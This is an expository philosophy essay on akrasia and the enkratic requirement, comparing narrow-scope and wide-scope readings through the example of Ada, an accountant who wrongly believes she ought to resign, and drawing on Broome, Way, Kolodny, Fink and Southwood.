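# Can practical reason require intending what one believes one should do?

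## Oughts, reasons, intentions and rational requirements

Practical reason is the ability to work out what to do and to act on the answer. Philosophers study both the considerations that count for and against an action and how a person's beliefs, intentions and other attitudes must fit together for her to be rational. Both are relevant when someone concludes that she ought to do something. Most people expect her then to intend to do it, and think something has gone wrong if she does not. It is harder to say whether practical reason can require her to intend it, especially when her conclusion is mistaken.

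Suppose Ada keeps the accounts of a small charity. Last month she made an error in a budget. The trustees corrected it in an afternoon and told her to forget about it. Nobody else at the charity can do her job, and her father lives partly on her salary. Ada knows all this, but she overestimates how much the error matters and believes that she ought to resign. In fact, the reasons strongly favour staying. Yet she does not intend to resign. She has not decided to go, and this week she is booking the auditors for next spring.

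Ada overrates a budgeting error, but something else is also wrong with her state of mind. She believes she ought to resign and doesn't intend to. This mismatch would remain even if her belief were true, for example if she had stolen the money and rightly concluded that she ought to resign.

It also seems false that Ada ought to intend to resign. She ought to stay, so it would be strange to say that she also ought to intend to leave. This judgment assumes, as Coates spells out in *The Enkratic Requirement*, that any reason for doing something is a reason for intending to do it, and vice versa. If a mild toxin is the only antidote to a deadly poison, someone who has swallowed the poison has a reason to drink the toxin, and so a reason to intend to drink it. Coates limits the assumption to object-given reasons like this one, which come from what the intention is about. If a rich eccentric offered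 her money just for intending to drink the toxin, whether or not she drank it, the offer would give her a state-given reason, which comes from the benefits of having the attitude. It is controversial whether state-given reasons exist, but Ada's case involves no such offer.

### What Ada believes and what she lacks

Here, "ought" and "should" both refer to what a person has conclusive reason to do, all things considered. A reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action or an attitude. In *Reasons and rationality*, John Broome distinguishes normative reasons, which help to explain why a person ought to do something, from motivating reasons, which help to explain why she does it. Her father's need for the money is a normative reason for Ada to stay. If she stays because she dreads writing the letter, the dread is her motivating reason, and it may count very little in favour of staying.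 One normative reason can outweigh another, so Ada could have some reason to resign, such as a shorter journey to work somewhere else, without its being true that she ought to.

Ada's belief is about what she should do all things considered. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) helps show why this matters. Jimmy judges a dish of dry Wheaties healthier than a chocolate mousse, but picks the mousse. Nobody finds this puzzling, since health is only one respect in which a dessert can be better. If he had judged the Wheaties better all things considered and still picked the mousse, his choice would need some explaining.

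Ada lacks an intention to resign, which is more than a strong desire to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), Michael Bratman takes intending to involve a commitment to act. Someone who intends to do something tends to stick to that intention without reconsidering it, and reasons from it to the further steps it requires. Ada might long to leave, and even compose her farewell speech on the bus home, but she doesn't intend to resign as long as she treats the question as open or as settled in favour of staying.

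An intention is also different from a prediction, although the same words can express either. In *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) distinguished expressions of intention from estimates of the future by the kind of justification the speaker gives. Suppose Ada says "I am going to resign." If she justifies this by saying that the charity deserves a better accountant, she is expressing an intention. If she says instead that she always cracks under pressure by March, she is predicting what she will do, much as a colleague might. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because many philosophers hold that nobody intends to do something without believing that she will do it. On that view, intending includes a belief about the future, but not every forecast is an intention.

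### Petrol taken for gin

Both verdicts on Ada can be true only if they rest on different standards. The standard example of this difference comes from Bernard Williams (1981), in *Internal and external reasons*. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in front of him is gin, when it is petrol. Williams thought it natural to say that the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he has. Yet if he does drink it, he acts rationally relative to his false belief. Williams was asking whether a person's reasons depend on what already motivates her, but the case is still used outside that dispute because it separates what the facts support from what makes sense given the man's attitudes.

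A case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) suggests that the two standards can diverge even for someone who knows the facts. A madman wants above all to start a nuclear war, intends to start one, and knows that he can do so only by pressing a certain button. His intention to press the button coheres perfectly with the rest of his mind, but on any view that ties reasons to what is really of value, he ought not to have it. Philosophers who tie reasons to desires will disagree about the madman, but they too have to separate the standards in the petrol case, at least if they think that the facts settle which means would satisfy a desire. Ada resembles the madman in that she is missing no information about her job.

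Broome reserves the word "rational" for coherence. On his account, rationality depends only on the mind, so two people whose minds are otherwise exactly alike are equally rational. Whether someone does what her reasons require can also depend on facts outside her mind. Broome imagines someone who takes all the usual steps to insure her house but never reads the clause that excludes cedar shingle roofs. Whether she has insured the house depends on whether her roof is cedar or slate, though her mind may be the same either way. He also imagines a driver who ought to turn left but firmly believes, on strong but misleading evidence, that she ought to turn right. He thinks only a philosopher would call it rational for her to turn left.

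Others use "rationality" for more than coherence. Fogal (2017), in *On the Scope, Jurisdiction, and Application of Rationality and the Law*, calls coherence structural rationality and contrasts it with substantive rationality, which is responding correctly to the reasons within one's perspective. Fogal's example is Tom, who sincerely believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, but who has lost confidence in his own ability to fly after a third broken leg. Given his other beliefs, Tom should believe that he can fly, but given his evidence, he should not. Tom fails in both ways, and so does Ada, who weighs the budget error badly (a substantive failing) and does not intend what she thinks she ought to do (a structural one). The man with the petrol has neither failing, and Fogal points out that it is not irrational in any sense for him to drink. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which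 Reasons?*, argue that structural rationality is not a matter of responding to reasons of any kind, so appealing to the person's evidence instead of the facts would not help.

A rational requirement is a demand that a person's attitudes fit together, whatever the facts outside her mind. Fogal compares such requirements to laws. When Jill takes Jack's bike without asking, the law against theft explains why her act is illegal. Similarly, a rational requirement is meant to explain why a given combination of attitudes is irrational. The comparison leaves open whether anybody ought to comply. Broome uses the example of fashion, which at present requires men not to wear bell-bottoms. It does not follow that a man ought not to wear them, or even that he has a reason not to. Broome thinks the same is true of rationality, though it is harder to see. If a demon will destroy the world unless you hold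 some contradictory beliefs, your reasons may well require you to hold them, even though you will then be less than fully rational.

### Akrasia and the enkratic requirement

Ada's condition, believing that one ought to do something but not intending to do it, is called akrasia. The term also has an older and wider use, for acting against one's own judgement. Donald Davidson's influential 1970 definition follows that use. It says that a person acts incontinently when she does one thing intentionally, believes that an alternative is open to her, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. Ada meets this definition while she is on the phone to the auditors, but she meets the narrower one even when she is asleep, because it does not require her to be acting.

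Coates gives good grounds for defining akrasia by intention rather than action. People can fail to do what they believe they should because they are clumsy or have a reasonable but false belief about how to do it, and neither is a failure of rationality. People can also do what they believe they should and still be irrational. Suppose Sara is tipsy and believes she should drink no more alcohol this evening. She decides to have another beer anyway, but accidentally picks up an alcohol-free one. She does what she believed she should, but her state of mind is as irrational as it would have been if the beer had contained alcohol. Coates also leaves open whether akrasia is the same as weakness of will, which some philosophers think consists in irrationally revising one's intentions. Ada has not revised any intention, since she never intended to resign.

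Some philosophers have denied that anyone can be in a state like Ada's. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates declares that nobody who believes another course of action to be better, and possible, will continue on the present one. R. M. Hare defended a modern version in 1952. He argued that sincerely judging that one ought to do something involves accepting a command to oneself, and that a person who sincerely accepts such a command carries it out if she can. So Hare would have to say that Ada is either psychologically unable to resign or only repeating what other people would say she ought to do. Some people surely fit each description, but J. L. Austin described a diner who calmly, without any loss of control, takes two segments of an ice-cream bombe cut to provide one for each guest. Most readers will find this behaviour familiar, and it is hard to see why Ada's case should be any less possible.

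The enkratic requirement is the rational requirement that akrasia violates. In Broome's rough wording, rationality requires of you that you intend to do a thing if you believe your reasons require you to do it. He calls this requirement "enkrasia", and *Enkrasia* (2013) gives a much more complicated exact version. The rough wording is ambiguous, because the "if" could belong inside what rationality requires (the wide-scope reading) or outside it (the narrow-scope reading).

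The requirement is also modest. Coates calls it local, meaning that it concerns how a few of a person's attitudes fit together, not whether she is rational all things considered. Someone who believes she should go on a foolish fad diet, and therefore intends to, satisfies it. If Ada decided tonight to resign, she would satisfy it too, though she would be making a serious mistake.

### Means and ends

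Much of the debate over requirements like this one concerns a related requirement, means-end coherence, which requires one to intend the means one believes necessary to an end one intends. It has attracted so much attention partly because some philosophers have held that taking the means to one's ends is the whole of practical rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives a simple example of a violation, in which someone intends to shop for groceries today and believes that to do so she must get on her bike now, but does not intend to get on it.

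Stating the breach exactly takes some care. A person who intends to go to Alaska need not intend to fly there if she could also go by sea, so the means has to be one that she believes necessary. Even that is not enough. A dentist may believe that she cannot pull a tooth without causing pain, and she can coherently intend to pull it without intending the pain, because she expects the pain to come whether she intends it or not. She does have to intend to use her instruments. Timing matters as well, since a new doctoral student need not already intend to file the final paperwork if she trusts herself to intend it when the day comes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality therefore counts a person as incoherent at a time *t* when three things are true of her:

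- at *t* she intends to do E;
- at *t* she believes that she will do E only if, at *t*, she intends to do M;
- at *t* she does not intend to do M.

Ada's counterpart here is a character Fogal borrows from Kieran Setiya and calls Jane. Jane intends to count the blades of grass in her garden. She knows that she will never finish unless she keeps a record of which blades she has counted, but she can't be bothered to keep one, so every morning she starts again. Given her goal, Jane should be keeping a record. But she shouldn't be counting grass in the first place, so she shouldn't be keeping a record either.

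Results about one requirement often carry over to the other because breaches of the two have the same form. In each, a person has certain attitudes but lacks an intention, and she can end the breach by forming the intention or by giving up one of the attitudes that call for it. We can ask whether Jane must intend to keep records or must only avoid her present combination of attitudes, and the same question arises about Ada and her resignation. Some philosophers tie the requirements more closely. On one such view, a person who is means-end incoherent ought to form a belief about which of her attitudes to change, and the enkratic requirement then applies to that belief.

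The likeness is limited because Ada cannot drop a belief simply by deciding to, whereas Jane can drop her project that way. If Ada has no means at all of changing her belief, she can stop being akratic only by forming the intention.

The question whether practical reason can require Ada to intend what she believes she ought to do therefore has two readings. On the first, the question is whether reason can forbid her to hold the belief while lacking the intention. Ada as she is would violate such a prohibition, but she would comply with it if she came to see how little the budget error matters and so dropped the belief. On the second, the question is whether reason can demand the intention itself. She could then comply only by intending to resign, even though she ought to stay.

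## What the requirement says: narrow and wide scope

The two readings differ in what "rationality requires" applies to. Let B stand for Ada's believing that she ought to resign, I for her intending to resign, and R(...) for "rationality requires of Ada that ...". The narrow-scope reading is then:

B → R(I)

In words, if Ada believes that she ought to resign, then rationality requires her to intend to resign. The wide-scope reading is:

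R(B → I)

On the wide-scope reading, rationality requires of Ada that, if she believes she ought to resign, she intends to resign. The requirement covers this whole conditional, whereas on the narrow-scope reading it covers only the intention and applies only if she has the belief.

The arrow is a material conditional, so "B → I" is false only when B is true and I is false. It doesn't imply that the belief causes or supports the intention. As Fink points out in *The Property of Rationality*, requiring this conditional is therefore the same as forbidding the belief without the intention. Ada can be in any of four states.

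| Ada's state | Wide reading: is "B → I" true? | Narrow reading: what must she intend? |
|---|---|---|
| Believes she ought to resign, intends to | Yes | To resign, and she does |
| Believes she ought to resign, does not intend to | No | To resign, and she does not |
| Does not believe she ought to resign, intends to | Yes | Nothing |
| Does not believe she ought to resign, does not intend to | Yes | Nothing |

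Ada might be in the third state because she wants a job nearer home and thinks either choice would be fine. "Does not believe" also covers having no view on the matter.

On both readings, Ada violates the requirement in only one of the four states, the one she is in. The readings differ over what is wrong there. On the narrow reading, the fault is the missing intention, which rationality requires of her as long as she has the belief. On the wide reading, the fault is the combination of having the belief and lacking the intention. In *The Symmetry of Rational Requirements*, Way takes the distinctive wide-scope claim to be that a combination of attitudes can be irrational even if no part of it is irrational on its own.

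### Detachment and bootstrapping

To detach is to derive an unconditional requirement from a conditional one together with the truth of its condition. The narrow reading permits this by ordinary logic, and the result is awkward if people ought to do what rationality requires of them:

1. If Ada believes that she ought to resign, rationality requires her to intend to resign.
2. Ada believes that she ought to resign.
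3. So rationality requires her to intend to resign.
4. If rationality requires someone to have an intention, she ought to have it.
5. So Ada ought to intend to resign.

The conclusion is false, because Ada ought to stay. Her job, her father and the budget are as they were before she formed the belief. If a reason for intending to do something is also a reason for doing it, the argument also implies that she ought to resign, so her mistaken belief would have made itself true. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Shackel (2018) argues in *Scope or focus?* that if believing you ought to do something made it so, you could make it true that you ought to murder your aunt merely by believing it.

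Weakening the fourth step doesn't help much. Fink assumes only that whenever rationality requires something of you, you have some reason, perhaps a slight one, to do it. Suppose somebody spikes your coffee with a pill that leaves you believing you ought to kill yourself. The narrow reading and Fink's assumption together imply that you now have a reason to intend to kill yourself, though you had none before you drank the coffee.

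Schroeder (2005), in *Instrumental Mythology*, doubts that we can trust intuitions that there is no reason at all to do something. He claims that you have a reason to eat your car, namely that it contains the recommended daily allowance of iron. This sounds absurd, partly because people who say "there is a reason" normally mean one worth attending to. It sounds a little less absurd once he adds that this reason is about as poor as reasons get. Schroeder is discussing reasons that come from having ends, but a defender of the narrow reading could also say that there is a reason in the coffee case, though a very poor one. This would make bootstrapped reasons easier to tolerate, but it would not help with the five-step argument about Ada, which concludes that she ought to have the intention, all things considered.

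The defender could also reject the fourth step and hold that rationality, like fashion, has requirements that people may have no reason to meet. Way thinks the narrow reading still faces a problem. If someone's belief about what she ought to do comes from wishful thinking, an intention based on it would also be irrational, so it is implausible that rationality requires her to form one. Way credits John Brunero with another version of the point, that if she gives up the irrational belief and forms no intention, it seems wrong to say she has failed to do something rationality required.

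These cases have less force against someone who uses "rationality" only for coherence. She can say that coherence requires the intention even though the person's evidence counts against it. Conflicting beliefs are harder for her to handle. Suppose Ada, thinking of the budget, believes she ought to resign and, thinking of her father, also believes she ought not to. On the narrow reading, rationality requires Ada to intend to resign and also requires her to intend not to, and nobody can coherently do both. On the wide reading, Ada can comply by giving up one belief and intending what the other calls for.

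The wide reading blocks the five-step argument at its third step. From R(B → I) and B, it does not follow that R(I). Fink compares the inference to a familiar mistake about necessity. Necessarily, if a man is unmarried, he is a bachelor. Tom is unmarried. It doesn't follow that Tom is necessarily a bachelor, since he could have married. Schroeder's explanation is that an ought passes to what is necessary for complying with it and not to what is merely sufficient. If you ought to buy a gallon of milk and the shop stocks a single brand, you ought to buy that brand. If it stocks two, you ought to buy one or the other, but it isn't true of either brand that you ought to buy it. Ada likewise has more than one way to make the conditional true. (A belief that she could not give up would look more like the shop with one brand.)

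The wide reading is better at blocking bootstrapped oughts than bootstrapped reasons. Schroeder reports Joseph Raz's view that a reason to buy milk is a reason to buy brand A and a reason to buy brand B, though not a further reason to buy both. If Raz is right and Ada has a reason to satisfy the wide requirement, then she has a reason to intend to resign after all, since intending it is one way to satisfy the requirement. Defenders of the wide reading have to reject Raz's principle, deny that there is any reason to be coherent, or accept some very weak bootstrapped reasons.

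Not every conditional ought should have wide scope. One of Shackel's examples is "If Fred is starving, you ought to feed him". If Fred is starving, we readily conclude that you ought to feed him. "If you want to kill your aunt for her money, you ought to poison her" has the same grammar, but nobody would conclude that someone who wants to do this ought to poison their aunt. We can write the first sentence as p → O(q) and the second as O(p → q), with O for "ought". But Shackel points out that we knew bootstrapping was a fault before anyone thought about the scope of "ought". He thinks the formulas reflect a deeper difference between two kinds of fact. Fred's starvation is enough by itself to make it true that you ought to help him, but believing that you ought to do something isn't enough unless you also ought to have that belief. Shackel assumes that nobody ought to believe a falsehood, so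 Ada's belief doesn't meet this condition. He seems right that we can't tell from the symbols alone which formula is true, though they make it easier to see what each commits us to.

### Broome's formula

Schroeder traces the wide reading to Thomas Hill (1973), Patricia Greenspan (1975) and Stephen Darwall (1983), who were mostly concerned with means and ends. Broome (1999) added a general account in *Normative requirements (Rationality, correct reasoning)*. He argued that requirements of this sort, and not reasons, govern correct reasoning about what to believe and what to do, and that philosophers had made several mistakes by confusing requirements with reasons. On such an account, Ada's belief can be connected with the intention to resign without being a reason for it. By 2005 Schroeder was calling the wide reading the standard contemporary account of instrumental reason, and Way describes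 Broome as its most influential defender.

The short formula R(B → I) is only an approximation. When Broome came to state the requirement exactly, in 2013, he kept the wide scope and added several conditions inside it. In paraphrase, rationality requires of a person that, if

- she believes at a time *t* that she herself ought to bring something about,
- she believes at *t* that, if she herself were then to intend it, it would come about because of that, and
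- she believes at *t* that, if she herself were not then to intend it, it would, because of that, not come about,

then she intends it at *t*.

The time matters because people change their minds. Suppose Ada believed in March that she ought to resign, gave up the belief in April, and formed the intention in May because she had found a better job. Her intention in May does not make her state in March coherent, and her belief in March did not oblige her to intend anything in April.

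The words "she herself" exclude two kinds of case. In the first, Ada may believe that the charity's funding ought to be more secure without thinking that anyone in particular ought to secure it. Broome (2013), in *Ought*, calls this an unowned ought. It describes a desirable state of affairs, whereas an owned ought belongs to a particular agent. In the second, Ada believes that a particular person ought to do something but doesn't realise that she is that person. Suppose she reads an anonymous account of an accounting error that she has forgotten making, and concludes that whoever made it ought to resign. She isn't akratic for not intending to resign.

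The remaining conditions concern what the person thinks an intention would achieve. Ada may believe she ought to stop dreading Monday mornings, but also that intending to stop would make no difference. She isn't irrational if she lacks the intention. She may also believe she ought to be out of the office by seven, knowing that the caretaker makes everybody leave at half past six. An intention would be unnecessary here, because she expects to be out by seven whether or not she intends to be.

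Fink also limits whom the requirement covers, assuming that rationality requires nothing of someone who lacks the capacity to reason. Ada has that capacity. She also meets Broome's conditions, since she believes that she will resign if she intends to and that she won't otherwise. The short formula is therefore accurate enough for her case.

### Conscience and rationalisation

The wide reading avoids bootstrapping by giving Ada more than one way to comply, but this invites the objection that it treats a bad way as equal to a good one. Way takes this symmetry objection from later work by Schroeder. A person can follow her conscience, forming an intention because she believes she ought to act, or she can rationalise, changing her belief about what she ought to do because she isn't going to do it anyway. Both satisfy R(B → I), but rationalising is a vice.

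Suppose Ada cannot face writing her resignation letter. She notices that she is never going to write it and concludes that she can't have been obliged to resign. Her new belief is true, and she is no longer akratic. But she reached that belief by rationalising, and Way agrees that rationalising is a mistake even for people who ought to give up their original belief about what they should do.

The same worry applies to means-end coherence, which can be satisfied in one additional way. Jane, who intends to count the grass, could start keeping a record, abandon the project, or stop believing that she needs a record. Abandoning a project because one can't be bothered to take the means is irresolute, at least when the project is more worthwhile than Jane's. It seems even worse to stop believing that the means is necessary just because one isn't going to take it.

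Way replies that being rational takes more than complying with wide requirements. People can also form, keep and drop attitudes on good or bad grounds. Someone may believe what her evidence supports and still be irrational in believing it, if she does so out of wishful thinking. So whatever we decide about scope, we need basing principles, which specify when one attitude is a suitable basis for forming or revising another. Brunero, too, has argued that the asymmetries are compatible with wide scope.

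Way sketches two accounts of what such principles might be. The first likens good basing to valid argument, which never leads from truth to falsehood. An attitude is a suitable basis for another only if the second must be correct whenever the first is. If Ada's belief that she ought to resign is true, the intention to resign is correct too, so the belief meets this condition. The belief that she will not resign could be true even if she ought to, so it is not a suitable basis for dropping the belief that she ought to. On the second account, whether a belief is a suitable basis for a change of attitude depends on whether its content, if true, would be a reason for the change. The fact that Ada will not resign would not be a reason to think that she needn't.

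Schroeder anticipated a reply along these lines and argued that it collapses the wide reading into the narrow one. If another principle forbids Ada to change her belief, she can satisfy both it and the wide requirement only by intending to resign. This would be a serious problem if the principle forbade her ever to change her mind about what she ought to do, but Way's principles forbid only changing it on bad grounds. Ada can reread the trustees' message, see that they regard the matter as closed, and drop the belief for that reason. She then complies with both the wide requirement and the basing principle without intending to resign.

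The wide requirement is still needed alongside these principles. An akratic person may hold each of her attitudes on good grounds, and then she violates no basing principle. Way concludes that breaking the wide requirement always makes a person irrational, but satisfying it is not enough to make her rational. This agrees with Broome's later view, in Broome (2023), *Recent Writings on Normativity and Rationality, to 6 July 2023*, that enkrasia is one requirement of rationality among many.

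Shpall (2011), in *Enkrasia, Rationality, and Commitment*, approaches akrasia through the everyday idea that having some attitudes can commit us to having others. He models this rational commitment on the moral commitment that comes with a promise. The comparison suggests a way to accept the asymmetry without the narrow requirement. We could say that Ada's belief commits her to intending to resign, whereas her lack of an intention does not commit her to any change of belief. A commitment of this kind need not settle what she ought to do, since a promise to do something terrible does not settle that either. This view is attractive because it explains why akrasia looks like a failure to follow through.

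### States and processes

Niko Kolodny's version of the symmetry objection concerns how people get out of irrational states. Way quotes an example from *Why Be Rational?* (2005), in which a bolt of lightning jolts Kolodny out of a state of having two inconsistent beliefs. His new state may be coherent, but he didn't reach it rationally. Kolodny therefore distinguishes requirements on states, which forbid having conflicting attitudes at any one time, from requirements on processes, which specify how a person should form, keep or revise her attitudes from then on to avoid or escape a conflict. He thinks that a bare ban on a state can't guide anyone, because it doesn't specify anything for her to do.

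Kolodny argues that a process requirement can't give Ada two ways out of her conflict, intending to resign and giving up the belief that she ought to. On his test, a requirement can allow two ways out only if she can reason her way along each of them, starting from the conflict itself. Ada can reason from the content of her belief, that she ought to resign, to an intention to resign. She can't reason from her lack of that intention to giving up the belief, because a missing intention has no content to reason from. (The belief that she lacks the intention has content, but it is a further attitude, which an akratic person need not have.) So Kolodny's process requirement is narrow in scope. Someone who believes that she ought to do something and doesn't intend to do it must form the intention on the basis of that belief's content.

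Way rejects Kolodny's test. In the version of the story where Ada has stolen the money, she knows that she ought to resign. Nothing she is aware of may give her rational grounds for dropping this belief, and it would be strange to want any, since the belief amounts to knowledge. She is still akratic, and her mistake may still be the combination of believing she ought to resign and not intending to. The test would rule this out merely because her belief is too well supported to give up.

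Way thinks that rational requirements can have wide scope even if they govern processes. Kolodny's wide version would require Ada either to form the intention on the basis of her belief or to drop the belief on the basis of lacking the intention. The second option is hopeless, but we can leave out the bases, require her only to form the intention or drop the belief, and use basing principles to distinguish good ways of doing so from bad ones. This version still requires her to do something. It is also more lenient where leniency seems right. A person who thinks she ought to resign might form the intention directly from the facts that make resigning a good idea, rather than from her belief that she ought to resign. She need not be irrational, but she fails to comply with Kolodny's version.

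Way concedes that if a belief is rational and the person can't drop it by reasoning, then forming the intention may be the only rational way forward, and we might say that rationality requires it. This is compatible with his wide-scope view, which allows rationality to require things other than combinations but denies that it requires the intention *whenever* someone has the belief. The concession applies to the thief but not to Ada as she is, because her belief rests on bad weighing and she has good grounds for giving it up.

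### Whether full rationality can decide between them

Both columns of the table of Ada's states mark the same row as a violation. Broome generalized this into a claim that Fink sets out and then attacks. In every possible situation, rationality requires a set of things of you, and you are fully rational in that situation just when everything in the set is true of you. On the wide reading, the set always contains "B → I". On the narrow reading, it contains I in the situations where B is true. Either way, as far as this requirement is concerned, you fall short exactly when you have the belief and lack the intention. So Broome concluded that we can't choose between the readings by first working out who is fully rational. Kolodny, who had thought the difference between the readings crucial, wrote that it now seemed "almost negligible".

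Fink replies that this holds only if nothing else changes when one reading replaces the other. Some requirements may depend on others. Suppose that whenever rationality requires a person to intend something, it also requires her to have some further attitude, C. A person might have the belief and the intention but lack C. On the narrow reading, her belief means that rationality requires the intention, and therefore also C, so she isn't fully rational. On the wide reading, rationality doesn't require the intention itself, so it doesn't require C either, and she can be fully rational.

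Fink's example uses a related requirement, the one against contradictory beliefs about what one ought to do. A smoker believes that she ought to give up. She also believes that if she talks to Simon, a keen and very persuasive smoker, she will come to believe that it is not the case that she ought to. She intends to talk to him anyway. Fink proposes a principle he calls Safety, under which rationality requires you not to intend anything you believe will give you an attitude you are rationally required not to have. On the narrow reading, because she believes she ought to give up, she is required not to have the contradictory belief, so Safety forbids her to plan the conversation. On the wide reading, she is required only not to hold both beliefs together, so she may plan it.

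It seems coherent to plan to meet someone who will probably change your mind, especially if you expect his arguments to be good. If so, and if Safety is true, the narrow reading of the consistency requirement is false. But a defender of that reading can reply that the smoker is required not to believe the opposite only while she believes that she ought to give up. If she expects Simon to remove that belief, she expects the requirement to lapse, so she doesn't expect to break it. Fink would find this reply hard to dismiss, because he already restricts Safety to attitudes that a person would have while she is required not to have them. The reply doesn't affect his logical point, which is that Broome's proof covers only systems of requirements that differ in the one swapped requirement, and a swap can bring further differences with it.

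### Which repair Ada should make

Ada can satisfy the wide requirement by forming the intention or by dropping the belief. She would also satisfy it if she dropped the belief and decided to leave anyway, though she would then have a sound view of the budget error and still intend to abandon a job she ought to keep. R(B → I) does not favour any of these outcomes over the others.

To choose well, she has to go back to the facts she weighed badly. They count in favour of giving up the belief, and according to Way's basing principles, she should give it up because of them, not because she dreads writing the letter. If she had stolen the money, the same formula would apply, but she should keep the belief and form the intention.

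Some philosophers object that the wide reading gives a person little direction, while the narrow reading at least specifies the attitude she should form. In Ada's case, however, that attitude is the intention to leave a job she ought to keep.

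## Whether there is a requirement to intend what one believes one ought to do

Both readings assume that some requirement of rationality connects Ada's belief with an intention, and they differ only over its form. Broome gives two arguments for this assumption. The first is that the enkratic requirement is a requirement of rationality because akrasia is irrational and the requirement is just not to be akratic. The second is that a person who thinks "I ought to do it, so I shall" reasons correctly, and that people can satisfy the requirement by reasoning this way.

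The argument from reasoning is also part of Broome's answer to the question of how people often come to intend to do something because they believe they ought to. Broome wants to explain how they bring themselves to intend things "by their own efforts". Southwood, in *The Motivation Question*, explains why it isn't enough for Broome to say that human beings are disposed to intend what they think they ought to do. Suppose Ada woke up tomorrow intending to resign, because her belief that she ought to had somehow produced the intention overnight. The disposition would have produced her intention, but she would not have made up her mind.

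### From "I ought to" to "I shall"

Broome calls the process enkratic reasoning. A person who reasons this way starts from the beliefs that she ought to do something and that it is up to her whether she does it, and derives an intention to do it. Requiring the second belief excludes cases like Ada's leaving the office by seven, which she expects to do whether or not she intends to. On Broome's account, a rule of reasoning is correct if rationality permits a person to base the concluding attitude on the attitudes she starts from. He counts reasoning as something she does because she follows the rule, whereas a computer's program merely causes its behavior.

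Southwood doubts that following the enkratic rule is enough for practical reasoning. He imagines a man playing a game with a book that lists everything the man believes he ought to do and thinks is up to him. The player opens the book at random, and the first entry he notices says that he ought to spend the weekend finishing a manuscript. He forms the intention to do so by following the rule exactly. Yet he hasn't decided how to spend the weekend, because he was never asking himself that. Southwood thinks Broome can fix this fairly easily by adding that practical reasoning must aim at settling whether to do some particular thing.

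Another of Southwood's objections is harder to repair. He proposes that one attitude can rationally rest on another only if the content of the second would be an apt answer to the question "why?". An apt answer may still be false. If a man says he is travelling to Ecuador because he is going to Caracas, which he takes to be in Ecuador, his answer is apt even though he is wrong about where Caracas is. But if someone asks Southwood why he is sending a paper to the journal *Analysis*, "Because I ought to, and it's up to me" is not an apt answer. Apt answers would mention that the paper is short or that the journal has published others on the topic. These facts help to explain why he ought to send it there, and saying that he ought to adds nothing to them. Similarly, if a trustee asked Ada why she was leaving, "Because I got the budget wrong" would be an apt answer, though a poor reason, whereas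 "Because I ought to" would make the trustee ask again.

Southwood concludes that enkratic reasoning isn't correct reasoning and that people seldom engage in it. But he thinks that someone who swims out to an unconscious surfer can aptly say she is morally required to, and that this moral belief can move her before she has formed any view about what she ought to do all things considered. Broome's account covers only the all-things-considered belief, so it doesn't explain her motivation.

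The test is persuasive when a person knows the reasons behind her verdict, but sometimes she doesn't. Suppose a solicitor tells Ada that she ought to sign a form by Friday and doesn't say why. Ada trusts him, so she believes she ought to sign, and she does. She has no facts about the form to cite, and "Because I ought to; my solicitor says so" seems a normal thing for her to say. Enkratic reasoning may have a place after all, at least for people who act on advice.

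Southwood's objection counts against Broome's explanation more than against the requirement. Broome worried that if enkratic reasoning were impossible, people could satisfy the requirement only through automatic processes, which would make it unlikely to be a genuine requirement. Southwood suggests another way to satisfy it by reasoning. If Ada had stolen the money, she could reason from "I stole the money" to an intention to resign. Her belief that she ought to resign because of the theft would guide this reasoning without being one of its premises.

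Byeong D. Lee rejects both of Broome's arguments. Lee denies that "I ought to, so I shall" expresses a genuine rule of reasoning, and also denies that we should understand the enkratic requirement in terms of akrasia. If the second denial is right, the irrationality of akrasia doesn't establish the requirement. If both are right, Broome hasn't shown that the requirement exists, though it could exist anyway. Ada still seems irrational, and Lee's objections leave room for other explanations of why.

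### Whether ordinary reasons already rule out akrasia

One such explanation needs no special rule. In *Intentions, Akrasia, and Mere Permissibility*, Way examines a view he calls disjunctivism, on which an akratic person always either believes something she should not believe or fails to intend something she should intend. Ada as she is makes the first mistake, and Ada the thief makes the second. If this view is right, ordinary reasons for belief and intention guarantee that something is wrong with any akratic person. Disjunctivism is part of a more general position that Broome calls myth theory. Its defenders think that anyone who responds correctly to her reasons will automatically be coherent, so coherence needs no requirements of its own.

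For disjunctivism about akrasia to be true, there must be no cases in which someone permissibly believes that she should do something that it is not true that she should do. Way calls the claim that there are none weak infallibilism:

If you permissibly believe that you should do A, then you should do A.

Weak infallibilism looks implausibly strong, since people make reasonable mistakes about most things, but Way argues that it is hard to avoid. Objectivists hold that what a person should do and believe depends on the facts of her situation, whether or not she knows them. All the objectivists Way knows of also hold that it is permissible to believe only what is true, and weak infallibilism follows immediately.

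Perspectivists hold that what a person should do and believe depends on the information available to her. Suppose you may take one of three envelopes. You know that A contains £70, and that one of B and C contains £100 and the other is empty, but not which is which. Picking B or C blindly is worth £50 on average, so it seems that you should take A, although you know that you wouldn't take it if you knew everything. Way thinks the same is true of belief. If you have no evidence on some question, you should suspend judgement, even though you wouldn't if you knew all the facts.

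If both what you should do and what you may believe depend on your perspective, the same considerations determine whether you should resign and whether you may believe that you should. It would then be surprising if you could permissibly believe the wrong answer. Way admits that this isn't a proof, because there could be reasons to believe that you should do something that are not reasons to do it, such as, perhaps, the solicitor's word. But perspectivists want reasons to be able to guide us, and it would be odd for them to say that our own well-supported beliefs can keep us from knowing what we should do.

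The argument is weakest against people who mix the two views. In Broome's example, a driver ought to turn left but has strong, misleading evidence that she ought to turn right. A disjunctivist has to say either that she shouldn't believe what her evidence strongly supports or that she ought to turn right. Both replies have defenders, but neither fits Broome's description of the case, which seems coherent.

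Disjunctivism may also pick out the wrong fault. Ada's belief would be just as false if she did intend to resign, yet she would no longer be akratic. Way sets this problem aside, but he mentions Kolodny's suggestion that people with conflicting attitudes are in a position to know that they are going wrong. Without looking at the budget again, Ada can tell that either her belief or her lack of an intention is at fault, simply by noticing that she believes she ought to resign and doesn't intend to. Someone with an ordinary false belief can't detect the mistake this way, so the suggestion helps explain why akrasia seems to be a distinctive failing.

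If disjunctivism is right, it follows by the standard logic of "ought" that Ada ought not to have her belief without the intention, so the wide-scope requirement would be true. Way thinks this would do little to help its defenders. They claim that the requirement explains what is wrong with akrasia, but here it would be a trivial consequence of other requirements that explain this.

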